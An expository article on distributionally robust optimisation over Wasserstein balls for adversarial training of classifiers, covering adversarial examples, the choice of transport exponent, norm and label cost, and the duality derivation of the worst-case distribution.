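# Distributionally robust optimisation over a Wasserstein-u ball for adversarial training

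## Adversarial training and the Wasserstein distance

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way to make decisions when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. The decision-maker picks a set of plausible distributions and minimises the average loss under the worst of them, rather than under one assumed distribution. In machine learning, the decision is the choice of a model's parameters. A common choice of set is a ball in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into another. A model that does well across such a ball should withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs, so researchers use the method as a form of adversarial training.

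### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been altered, usually by too little to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon". This is now the standard illustration, reprinted in surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Their method computes a single gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and shifts every input coordinate by the same small amount in that direction. A maxout network, which differs in design from GoogLeNet, misclassified 89.4% of the inputs they made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

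The weakness remains after a decade of work on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every permitted change. Researchers estimate it by running strong attacks and counting the images that the network still labels correctly. A better attack could only lower the count, so an estimate of zero is exact.

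### Standard adversarial training

Let x be an input, y its label and θ the model's parameters. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is large when the model's prediction for x is far from y. If the data follow a distribution P, ordinary training aims to find the θ that minimises the expected loss, the average of ℓ over P. Since P is unknown, in practice one minimises the average loss over n training points instead. This is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each training point. A low average does not guarantee a low loss at inputs very close to the training points, which is where adversarial examples lie.

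Standard adversarial training deals with this by putting a maximum inside the expectation:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each data point separately, adversarial training seeks the change δ of size at most ε that raises the loss most. It then chooses θ to minimise the average of these worst losses. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) centres on this min-max problem and traces problems of its type back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximum is generally intractable for deep networks. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding it is NP-hard when the network uses ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input. Practical training therefore uses a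 few steps of gradient ascent, which may miss the worst change.

### Norms and dual norms

The size of δ in the formula is its l_p norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_k|\delta_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For δ = (3, −4), the l_1 norm is 7, the sum of the absolute values, and the l_2 norm is 5, the ordinary length. As p grows, the l_p norm approaches the largest absolute value of any coordinate, here 4, which is the l_∞ norm. The attack on the CIFAR-10 network used an l_∞ limit, which limits the change to each colour value separately.

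For small ε, the loss is nearly linear in the change δ, so it rises by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the l_p norm of δ is at most ε, the largest possible value of g·δ is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the l_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The l_2 norm is its own dual, and l_1 and l_∞ are dual to each other. For example, with g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the most damaging change under an l_∞ limit is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by about 0.7. This is the sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under an l_2 limit, the most damaging change points along the gradient, (0.06, −0.08), and raises the loss by about 0.5. Under an l_1 limit, it changes only the coordinate with the steepest gradient, (0, −0.1), and raises the loss by about 0.4.

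These gaps become very large in high dimensions, so a radius means little without its norm. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. If the gradient has the same magnitude m in each of them, an l_∞ limit of ε allows a rise of 3,072εm, while an l_2 limit of ε allows only about 55εm.

Linear regression with squared loss shows the dual norm at work without any approximation. The model predicts x·θ, so changing x by δ changes the error x·θ − y by θ·δ, which can take any value up to ε times the l_q norm of θ in either direction. The worst δ pushes the error further from zero, and the worst loss at that point is

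$$\big(|x\cdot\theta-y|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) extends this formula to Wasserstein balls.

### Couplings and the distance W_u

In their survey of the field, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, picture two distributions as two piles of sand. A coupling is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. It fixes how much sand goes from each place z to each place z′. Formally, a coupling γ of P and Q is a joint distribution over pairs (z, z′) in which z on its own follows P and z′ on its own follows Q. The plan thus picks up exactly the sand that P has and delivers exactly what Q needs. Many plans usually do this, and the Wasserstein distance takes the cheapest:

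$$W_u(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[\|z-z'\|_p^{\,u}\big]\Big)^{1/u}$$

Here γ ranges over all couplings of P and Q. Moving one unit of mass a distance d contributes d^u to the total, and the u-th root turns that total back into a distance. The exponent p defines the distance between two points, and u determines how quickly the contribution grows with that distance.

When both distributions sit on finitely many points, a coupling is a table of non-negative numbers with fixed row and column sums. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that finding the optimal table is then the classical transportation problem of linear programming. Suppose P puts weight ½ on each of the points 0 and 4 of a line, and Q puts weight ½ on each of 1 and 7. The points can be paired in two ways.

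| Plan | Cost with u = 1 | Cost with u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, and 4 to 7 | ½·1 + ½·3 = 2 | ½·1 + ½·9 = 5 |
| 0 to 7, and 4 to 1 | ½·7 + ½·3 = 5 | ½·49 + ½·9 = 29 |

Plans that split the mass between these two have costs in between, so the first plan has the lowest cost for both exponents. It gives W_1 = 2 and W_2 = √5, about 2.24. W_2 is larger because squaring gives extra weight to the longer move. If both points had moved by 2, the two distances would be equal.

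### The robust problem

Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, put these pieces together. For an exponent u of at least 1 and finite, and distances in the l_p norm, they state the problem

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde P:\;W_u(\tilde P,\,P)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde P}\big[\ell(\theta;\,x,\,y)\big]$$

In words: consider every distribution P̃ whose Wasserstein distance from the data distribution P is at most ε, take the largest expected loss that any of them produces, and choose the parameters θ that make this largest value as small as possible. (Strictly the maximum is a supremum, since it can happen that no single distribution attains it.)

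The inner problem is the maximisation, which holds θ fixed and searches the ball for the distribution on which the model does worst. Kuhn and colleagues call it "nature's subproblem" and regard it as the feature that sets distributionally robust optimisation apart, because the unknown is a whole distribution, which generally takes infinitely many variables to describe. The outer problem is the minimisation over θ. Since the worst distribution depends on θ, every parameter update requires a new search.

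Standard adversarial training takes the maximum inside the expectation, whereas the Wasserstein problem takes it outside. When u is finite, this lets an attacker move some points further by moving others less. Take two equally likely data points whose labels stay fixed. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit that the first point moves and by 3 for every unit that the second moves, and let ε = 1. Standard adversarial training allows each point one unit of movement, so the average loss rises by (1 + 3)/2 = 2. A W_1 ball of the same radius limits only the average movement, so the worst distribution leaves the first point where it is and moves the second by two units, and the average loss rises by (0 + 6)/2 = 3. At u = ∞, each point again has its own limit, and the problem reduces to standard adversarial training. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction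 in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, where they describe the pointwise method as a guard against local perturbations that gives no protection against a shift of the distribution as a whole.

Deng and colleagues treat this problem as an extension of their main subject, the adversarial influence function, which estimates how the best parameters start to move as ε grows from zero. When they define the robust parameters, they multiply ε by the average l_p norm of the inputs, so ε is a proportion of that norm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the average l_2 norm is 9.21, so ε = 0.01 means a radius of about 0.09. In the formula above, ε is the radius itself. They also warn that the problem becomes hard to solve once the sample replaces P.

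"Wasserstein adversarial examples" can also mean images altered by moving pixel mass within each image, which is a different problem from moving probability between whole data points.

### Where the formulation comes from

Most of the ideas come from operations research. According to Kuhn and colleagues' history, Herbert Scarf studied in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order against the worst demand distribution with a known mean and variance. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed robust optimisation, which drops probabilities and prepares for the worst value in a set. Scarf's kind of set always contains implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. A ball around a reference distribution avoids this problem, because one can shrink it until only the reference is left.

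The distance that defines such a ball comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to reshape one distribution into another most efficiently. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in the eighteenth century, and Leonid Kantorovich took it up again in 1942. Georg Pflug and David Wozabal were the first to optimise over a transport ball, in a 2007 study of investment portfolios. Gao and Kleywegt then covered every exponent u ≥ 1 and any distribution at the centre of the ball, and described the form of the worst-case distribution. Deng and colleagues rely on a variant of one of Gao and Kleywegt's results.

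### Why not a Kullback-Leibler ball

Other measures of difference between distributions also define balls, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the most familiar of them. For distributions on finitely many points it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

and it is infinite as soon as Q gives weight to a point where P has none. Around an empirical distribution this is decisive. Every distribution in the ball, whatever the radius, lives on the n training points and differs from the sample only in the weights. An altered panda is a new image, absent from the sample, so no Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample contains it.

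If both points of the two-point distribution on 0 and 4 move by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 for every u, while the divergence is infinite. If the points stay in place and their weights change from ½ and ½ to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is only 0.37, while W_1 is 1.6, because 0.4 of the mass has to travel 4 units. Reweighting is a sensible model of some dangers, such as a rare group becoming common in a population, but not of tampering with inputs. Sinha and colleagues point out that divergences of this family work well when the set of possible data points is fixed, and that a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions on points nobody has observed.

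Gao and Kleywegt show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence causes trouble even when new points are not the issue. They compare the grey-scale histograms of three versions of one image: the true picture, a low-contrast copy that the decision-maker has observed, and a version too dark to show much detail. Measured from the observed copy, the divergence is 5.05 for the true picture and 2.33 for the dark one, so any Kullback-Leibler ball large enough to include the true picture must also include the dark one. W_1 reverses the order, with 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one. The divergence compares the two histograms one grey level at a time and does not account for how far apart the levels are. Some related divergences, such as the Burg entropy, do allow mass on new points, but the amount they allow does not depend on how far away those points are.

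Which distributions lie in a Wasserstein ball depends on how the distance between points is measured. Under an l_p norm on pixels, an image of a panda with the faint pattern added is close to the original, as it should be. But sliding the whole picture a few pixels to the left produces an image that is far from the original, even though the change hardly matters to a person looking at it.

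## Choosing the exponent u, the norm and the treatment of labels

Solving the robust problem requires choosing the exponent u, the norm that measures the distance between two data points, and the penalty for changing a label. These choices determine which distributions lie in the ball, and therefore which attacks and shifts the model is trained to withstand.

### The exponent as the price of long moves

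Suppose all the data sit at a single point and an attacker moves a fraction a of the mass a distance d away. Only one transport plan does this, and it gives

$$W_u=(a\,d^{\,u})^{1/u}=a^{1/u}\,d$$

Moving 1% of the mass a distance 1 therefore gives W_1 = 0.01 and W_2 = 0.1. As u grows, a^{1/u} approaches 1 for every positive a, so W_∞ = 1. By the same formula, a fraction a of the mass can move at most ε/a^{1/u} within a ball of radius ε.

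| Exponent | Distance after moving 1% of the mass by 1 | How far 1% may move at radius 0.1 | How far 0.01% may move at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 |
| u = 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| u = ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The radius limits the average distance that mass travels at u = 1 and, as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) points out, the root-mean-square distance at u = 2. W_∞ is defined separately as the smallest distance τ for which some plan moves no mass further than τ. Kuhn and colleagues observe that only the longest move then matters, regardless of how much mass makes it.

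### Larger exponents give smaller balls

For a fixed radius, the Wasserstein ball shrinks as u grows. To see why, take two exponents u ≤ v and the cheapest plan for v, and let D be the distance that a randomly chosen grain of mass travels under that plan. Since t^{u/v} is a concave function of t, Jensen's inequality gives

$$W_u\;\le\;\big(\mathbb{E}[D^u]\big)^{1/u}\;\le\;\big(\mathbb{E}[D^v]\big)^{1/v}=W_v$$

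The first inequality holds because the plan may not be optimal for u. Every distribution within ε of P in W_v is therefore also within ε of P in W_u. The inner problem for v maximises over a subset of the distributions allowed for u, so its worst expected loss cannot be higher. The same holds for v = ∞.

In the earlier example, two equally likely points have losses that rise by 1 and by 3 per unit of movement. At radius 1, the worst distribution raises the average loss by 3 when u = 1, by √5 (about 2.24) when u = 2, and by 2 when u = ∞. When u = 2, it moves the first point by 0.45 and the second by 1.34.

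Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, give a formula that covers such cases for small radii. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at a data point, and let u* be the exponent with 1/u + 1/u* = 1. For u > 1, and a loss that never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved, the worst expected loss exceeds the ordinary one by about

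$$\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|_q^{\,u^*}\big]\Big)^{1/u^*}$$

At u = ∞ this is ε times the mean size of the gradient, at u = 2 it is ε times the root mean square size, and as u falls towards 1 it approaches ε times the largest size in the data. The distance each point moves is proportional to ‖g‖_q raised to the power u* − 1. At u = ∞ the power is zero and all points move equally far, while at u = 2 a point with a gradient twice as large moves twice as far.

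The formula does not cover u = 1 because long jumps still matter there, however small ε is. A share ε/d of the mass can jump a distance d, which can raise the average loss in proportion to ε, and the gradient at the data does not predict the loss that far away. At u = 2, only a share (ε/d)² can jump that far, so for small ε long jumps have little effect and the gradient determines how much the average loss can rise.

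### When the worst case is infinite

Besides spoiling an approximation, long jumps can make the average loss grow without limit. Take the loss x² on the real line, with all the data at 0 and a radius of 0.1. At u = 1, by the table above, an attacker can move 1% of the mass by 10, for an average loss of 1, or 0.01% of the mass by 1,000, for an average loss of 100. Moving smaller shares further raises the average loss without limit. At u = 2, moving 1% by 1 and moving 0.01% by 10 both give an average loss of 0.01, which is the most an attacker can achieve.

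Gao and Kleywegt capture the difference in a growth rate. Write z for a data point and fix any reference point z₀. Then

$$\kappa=\limsup_{\|z-z_0\|\to\infty}\frac{\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta;z_0)}{\|z-z_0\|^{u}}$$

κ measures how fast the loss grows far from the data relative to the transport cost, and it does not depend on z₀. For the loss x², κ is infinite at u = 1, equal to 1 at u = 2 and zero at any larger u. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst expected loss is infinite whenever κ is infinite and the radius is positive. If κ is finite, so is the worst expected loss, given a mild continuity condition. κ also helps to determine whether any distribution attains that value, which is covered in the derivation of the worst case. Changing from one l_p norm to another may change κ but cannot make a finite κ infinite, because any two of these norms differ by at most a constant factor in a fixed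 dimension.

Their advice on choosing u follows directly. Find the smallest exponent for which κ is finite,

$$\underline{u}=\inf\{u\ge 1:\ \kappa<\infty\}$$

and use an exponent at least that large. For linear regression with squared loss, the limit is 2. Anyone who used u = 1 there with fixed labels would find an infinite worst case for every θ except zero, and the outer problem would select a model that ignores its inputs. For the absolute error the limit is 1. It is also 1 for the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, applied to a ReLU network, since both the network's outputs and the loss grow at most linearly. The limit itself is not always safe: a loss that grows like d² log d has a limit of 2, yet its worst case at u = 2 is infinite.

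This problem does not formally arise for images, because pixel values are bounded. Gao and Kleywegt set κ to zero for bounded data, and any continuous loss then has a finite worst case. But with a small exponent, the ball still contains extreme distributions. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are about 55 apart in the l_2 norm, and an image moved that far no longer resembles a tampered photograph. A W_1 ball of radius 0.5 allows 0.9% of the mass to move that far, while a W_2 ball of the same radius allows 0.008%.

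### Why u = ∞ gives standard adversarial training

At u = ∞ no mass may travel further than ε, and the worst case can be written down at once. Assume for now that labels stay fixed. Define the adversarial loss at a data point as the highest loss within reach of it:

$$\ell_\varepsilon(z)=\max_{\|z'-z\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;z')$$

Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst expected loss over the W_∞ ball equals the average of ℓ_ε over P.

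1. Let P̃ be any distribution in the ball. Some plan turns P into P̃ without moving any mass further than ε, so the loss at the end of each move is at most ℓ_ε at its start. Averaging over the plan, the expected loss under P̃ is at most the average of ℓ_ε over P.
2. Now send every point z to a point within ε of it where the loss equals ℓ_ε(z). The resulting distribution lies in the ball, since no mass has moved further than ε, and its expected loss equals the average of ℓ_ε over P.

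The average of ℓ_ε over P is the objective of standard adversarial training, with the maximum inside the expectation.

For this argument, Kuhn and colleagues assume that the possible data points form a closed and bounded set, that the loss is upper semicontinuous (wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value) and that the expected loss under P is not minus infinity. The first two assumptions ensure that a worst point exists within reach of every z, and that one can choose these points so that the new distribution is well defined. Pixel values and the usual training losses satisfy these conditions, as does the loss that counts errors, provided that a tie between two classes counts as an error.

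According to Kuhn and colleagues, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt found the result in 2017 for centres with finitely many points, and later work extended it to any centre. The result explains why standard adversarial training is much simpler than the problem at finite u, because each data point has its own maximisation, independent of the others. Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, note that the usual dual problem, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, applies to finite exponents but not to u = ∞.

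### Which changes the norm makes cheap

The exponent u governs how an attacker may divide a budget among data points. The norm governs how the attacker may divide it among the coordinates of one point. For a gradient g, Deng and colleagues give the steepest direction of unit l_p norm. Its k-th coordinate is

$$\operatorname{sgn}(g_k)\,\frac{|g_k|^{\,q-1}}{\big(\sum_j|g_j|^{\,q}\big)^{1/p}}$$

For the earlier gradient (3, −4), this gives the following values, where the l_1 row is the limit as p falls to 1.

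| Norm | Steepest direction | Rise per unit moved |
|---|---|---|
| l_1 | (0, −1) | 4 |
| l_2 | (0.6, −0.8) | 5 |
| l_4 | (0.80, −0.88) | 5.9 |
| l_∞ | (1, −1) | 7 |

An l_1 limit suits a threat such as a few badly corrupted pixels, while an l_∞ limit suits a faint pattern over the whole image, like the one added to the panda image. Bai and colleagues call u the index of image-wise flexibility and the norm exponent the index of pixel-wise flexibility.

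At a fixed radius, the worst loss falls as the exponent u grows and rises as the norm's exponent p grows. This is because W_u averages over the data, whereas the l_p norm sums over coordinates without dividing by their number. A change of 0.01 to all 3,072 values of an image has size 30.72 in the l_1 norm but 0.01 in the l_∞ norm, so the l_∞ ball is the largest of the family.

Some authors use the same exponent for u and the norm, as Liu and colleagues do in defining the Wasserstein distance. At exponent 2, the budget then limits the sum of squared changes over every pixel of every image, divided by the number of images. An attacker can move budget between pixels in different images as freely as between pixels in the same image. With separate exponents, such as W_2 with l_∞, the attacker can still move budget between images, but each pixel within an image has its own limit.

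### Scaling the radius to the data

Deng and colleagues multiply ε by the average l_p norm of the inputs, so the choice of ε doesn't depend on the units of the data. If pixel values range from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the average norm and the radius both grow by a factor of 255, and the same ε describes the same ball.

The scaling also makes norms roughly comparable. If all 3,072 values in each image equal 0.5, the images' l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms are 1,536, 27.7 and 0.5, so ε = 0.01 gives radii of 15.4, 0.28 and 0.005. Changing every value by 0.005, or 1%, uses up the whole radius under each norm. The norms still differ in how much an attacker can change a few values while leaving the rest alone.

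The average is taken over the whole data set, so a faint image has the same absolute allowance as a bright one. Another drawback is that the average norm depends on the choice of origin. Subtracting the mean from every pixel, a common preprocessing step, does not change the distances between images, but it lowers the average norm and therefore the radius for a given ε.

### Whether labels may change

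In the problem of Deng and colleagues, P̃ is a distribution of pairs (x, y), so an attacker may in principle change labels as well as inputs. Their l_p norm treats the label as one more coordinate. Yet when they turn to a sample of n points, they use a program that moves only the inputs:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\delta_i\|_p^{\,u}\Big)^{1/u}\le\varepsilon$$

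The two problems can give different answers. Suppose a regression model with θ = 0 always predicts zero, and the loss is the absolute error |y|. Moving the inputs doesn't change the loss, but moving every label away from zero by ε raises the average loss by ε. Deng and colleagues bound the gap between their two problems by a quantity proportional to how fast the loss changes with x. That quantity is zero in this example, so the bound can hold only if labels stay fixed in both problems.

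Bai and colleagues make the restriction explicit by building it into the distance between data points:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|_p+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}$$

The second term is zero if the labels agree and infinite if they differ. Any plan that moves mass from one label to another therefore has infinite transport cost, so every distribution in the ball comes from moving inputs without changing their labels. The u = ∞ problem reduces to standard adversarial training under this same condition, since standard adversarial training also keeps labels fixed. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) gathers several candidate positions for each data point, all with the original label, and then divides the point's mass among them to raise the expected loss as far as the budget permits.

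An infinite label cost prevents mass from changing class, so each class keeps its share of the data, and a population in which a disease has become more common lies outside the ball at every radius. A finite cost c for changing a label allows the ball to include such populations. The attacker can then turn an image into one from the other class by changing both its appearance and its label, but can also change only the label, as a careless annotator might. If the inputs are fixed, the share of labels that can change at radius ε is (ε/c)^u for ε below c. With ε = 0.1 and c = 1, that share is 10% at u = 1, 1% at u = 2 and zero at u = ∞.

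Label changes can dominate the result. Suppose a two-class model gives probability 0.99 to the correct label of every image, so its average cross-entropy loss is 0.01. If 10% of the labels flip, the loss rises to 0.47, even though no pixel has changed. Training against a ball that allows such flips will make the model less confident everywhere, which is reasonable if the training labels contain mistakes but wasteful if the only concern is tampering with images.

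For numerical outcomes, an infinite cost is harder to defend because measured outcomes also contain errors. Bai and colleagues say that a regression task whose outcome can also be perturbed would need a different distance. Treating y as one more coordinate is then natural, though the result depends on the units of y. Recording prices in thousands of euros instead of euros makes the distance for a given price error a thousand times smaller. The same treatment makes little sense for class labels. If handwritten digits are labelled with the numbers 0 to 9, changing a 3 to a 4 moves the label one unit and changing it to a 9 moves it six, but the smaller distance does not make the first mistake more natural.

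### A shared budget or a limit for each input

The choice between finite and infinite u also determines the kind of adversary considered. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) distinguishes an adversary who perturbs data points from one who perturbs the data distribution. In a ball with finite u, the second adversary can divide a shared perturbation budget unevenly among data points.

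An attacker who can move some images further than ε by moving others less can lower accuracy further than one who faces the same limit on every image. Suppose a classifier gets half of its images wrong after a move of 0.5 and the other half only after a move of 1.2, and let ε = 1. With a limit on each image, the attacker defeats only the first half, so the accuracy is 50%. Defeating all the images takes an average move of 0.85 and a root-mean-square move of 0.92, which are both below 1, so the accuracy is zero in both the W_1 and W_2 balls. Bai and colleagues describe the same tactic, in which the attacker barely changes images close to the decision boundary so that it can make larger changes to those further away.

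The best argument for a shared budget comes from changes that are not designed as attacks. Suppose a hospital replaces one of its ten scanners, so that a tenth of its images move by 3 units and the rest stay the same. The root-mean-square move is 0.95, so a W_2 ball of radius 1 contains the new distribution. With a separate limit on each input, the radius would have to be 3 for every image to cover the same change, and training would also have to guard against many distributions in which all the scanners went wrong at once.

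A limit on each input suits deliberate tampering better than a budget shared across inputs. Deng and colleagues describe the attacker behind standard adversarial training as someone who sees the whole data set and can alter every point a little. Such an attacker usually needs to avoid notice, and this limits the change to each image separately, because leaving other images untouched does not hide a crude change to one. A shared budget allows such crude changes, and training against them may reduce accuracy in return for protection that will never be needed.

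A guarantee for a finite u also covers the per-input attacker, because the W_u ball contains the W_∞ ball of the same radius. The bound is looser, though, as in the two-point example. The reverse does not hold, because a model that resists every change of size ε may still do badly when a few inputs change a great deal.

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, expect users to want both kinds of protection. They write down an objective that adds the ordinary loss to weighted worst-case losses over a W_2 ball and a W_∞ ball. They don't try it because of the computation it would need. Instead, they start from networks that already resist per-input attacks and train them a little further against the W_2 ball.

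## Deriving the worst-case distribution

When u is finite, the data points share one transport budget, so the best perturbation of one image depends on how much damage the same budget could do elsewhere. Replacing the budget constraint with a penalty of λ per unit of transport cost removes this dependence. Each data point then has its own maximisation problem, as at u = ∞, and the only remaining unknown is the λ at which the attacker would use exactly the budget.

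### Replacing the search over distributions

With θ fixed, let ℓ(z) be the loss at a data point z, and let ‖·‖ be the chosen l_p norm. Labels stay fixed, so moving z means moving only its input.

As it stands, the inner problem contains a second optimisation. To check whether a distribution P̃ lies in the ball, one has to find the cheapest plan that turns P into P̃. Searching over plans directly removes the nesting. A cheapest plan always exists, so P̃ lies in the ball exactly when some plan γ produces it from P at an average cost of at most ε^u. An attacker can therefore choose γ and accept whatever distribution results:

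$$\sup_{\gamma:\;z\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\ell(z')\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\|z'-z\|^{u}\big]\le\varepsilon^{u}$$

The mass must start distributed according to P but may end anywhere. The expected loss and the transport cost are both averages over γ, so the problem is linear in γ, even when ℓ is the loss of a deep network.

Now take any λ ≥ 0. If a plan respects the budget, the unspent part of the budget is at least zero, so adding λ times that part to the expected loss cannot lower it:

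$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\ell(z')]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\ell(z')]+\lambda\Big(\varepsilon^{u}-\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\|z'-z\|^{u}\big]\Big)\;=\;\lambda\varepsilon^{u}+\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\ell(z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^{u}\big]$$

The last bracket holds the penalised loss, which is the loss at the destination minus the price of getting there. Whatever the plan does with the mass at z, the penalised loss cannot exceed its largest value over all destinations,

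$$\varphi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^{u}\big\}$$

Putting φ_λ(z) in place of the bracket gives an upper bound in which no plan appears. The bound holds for every plan within the budget and for every λ, so it also holds for the worst plan and the best λ:

$$\sup_{\tilde P:\;W_u(\tilde P,\,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}[\ell(z)]\;\le\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^{u}+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|^{u}\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

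The right-hand side is the dual problem. It replaces the optimisation over all distributions in the ball with a convex problem in a single unknown, but the inner supremum is hard to compute for a neural network.

The same formula covers an infinite cost for changing a label, provided the product of λ and that cost is defined as infinite when λ = 0. Otherwise, the attacker could change labels without penalty.

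### Why the bound is exact

So far we have shown only that the dual value is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves that the two are equal, using little more than the geometry of concave functions.

Let V(b) be the worst expected loss when the average transport cost is at most b, so the inner problem has the value V(ε^u). V is concave. Suppose two plans have average transport costs of at most b₁ and b₂. Applying the first to half of the mass at every point and the second to the other half gives a mixture with an average transport cost of at most (b₁ + b₂)/2 and an expected loss equal to the average of the two plans' losses. This holds for every such pair of plans, so V at the midpoint is at least the average of V(b₁) and V(b₂). The same argument works for other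 proportions.

A concave function is the lower envelope of the straight lines that lie above it. Among the lines of slope λ, the lowest one above V has the height

$$\lambda b+\sup_{b'\ge 0}\{V(b')-\lambda b'\}$$

at b. The supremum in this expression describes an attacker who may choose any budget b′ and pays λ per unit for it. Such an attacker faces no constraint, so they can choose the best destination for each data point separately, and the supremum equals the average of φ_λ over P. Minimising the height over λ then gives V(b) on one side and the dual on the other.

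The optimal λ is the slope of V, the amount by which the worst expected loss rises for each extra unit of budget. The budget is ε^u, so λ measures loss per unit of distance at u = 1 and per unit of squared distance at u = 2. The two values are therefore not comparable.

One step requires that choosing the best destination for each point separately does as well as choosing the best overall plan. Zhang and colleagues call this the interchangeability principle and prove that the dual is exact at every positive radius if and only if the principle holds for every λ > 0. For an empirical distribution it holds trivially, because there are only n starting points. For a general P, φ_λ could in theory be so irregular that its average is undefined, or there might be no way to select near-best destinations that yields a well-defined plan. Zhang and colleagues rule out both problems on every complete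 and separable metric space, which includes vectors of real numbers. The loss then only has to be measurable, with an expected value under P above minus infinity. It need not be convex or even continuous. If the growth rate κ is infinite, the primal and dual values are both infinite, so they still agree.

The exception is a radius of zero, where the dual value can exceed the worst-case expected loss. For example, if all the data are at 0 on the real line, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, an attacker with any positive radius can raise the expected loss to 1 by moving all the mass slightly. At radius zero no mass can move, so the expected loss is 0, but the dual value is still 1 because it is continuous in the radius.

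### The independent proofs

Several groups derived the dual separately. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, did so for u = 1 and an empirical centre, assuming that the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions on a convex set. Zhao and Guan derived a similar result, also for u = 1 and an empirical centre. Both derivations relied on existing duality theorems for moment problems, which are optimisations over distributions subject to finitely many conditions on averages.

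In 2016, two papers removed the restriction to samples. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved the result on compact sets, then extended it to larger spaces through a sequence of growing compact sets. Their transport cost can be any lower semicontinuous function, so it need not come from a distance. Gao and Kleywegt restricted the cost to powers of a distance but gave a constructive proof. Starting from the best λ, they built distributions inside the ball whose expected losses approach the dual value. Their proof is longer than that of Zhang and colleagues, but it shows what the worst case looks like.

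*Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the theorem to several transport costs, each with its own budget and Lagrange multiplier, for upper semicontinuous losses. An attacker might then have one budget for changing inputs and another for changing numerical outcomes, so the two kinds of change need not be measured on a common scale.

### From the optimal price to the worst case

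The derivation of the bound gives something away in two places. It credits the attacker with λ times any unspent budget, and it replaces the penalised loss at the actual destination with the best one available. A plan that loses nothing in either place attains the dual value and is therefore a worst case. Such a plan sends every data point to a maximiser of

$$\ell(z')-\lambda^{*}\|z'-z\|^{u}$$

where λ* is the optimal price, and it spends the whole budget unless λ* is zero.

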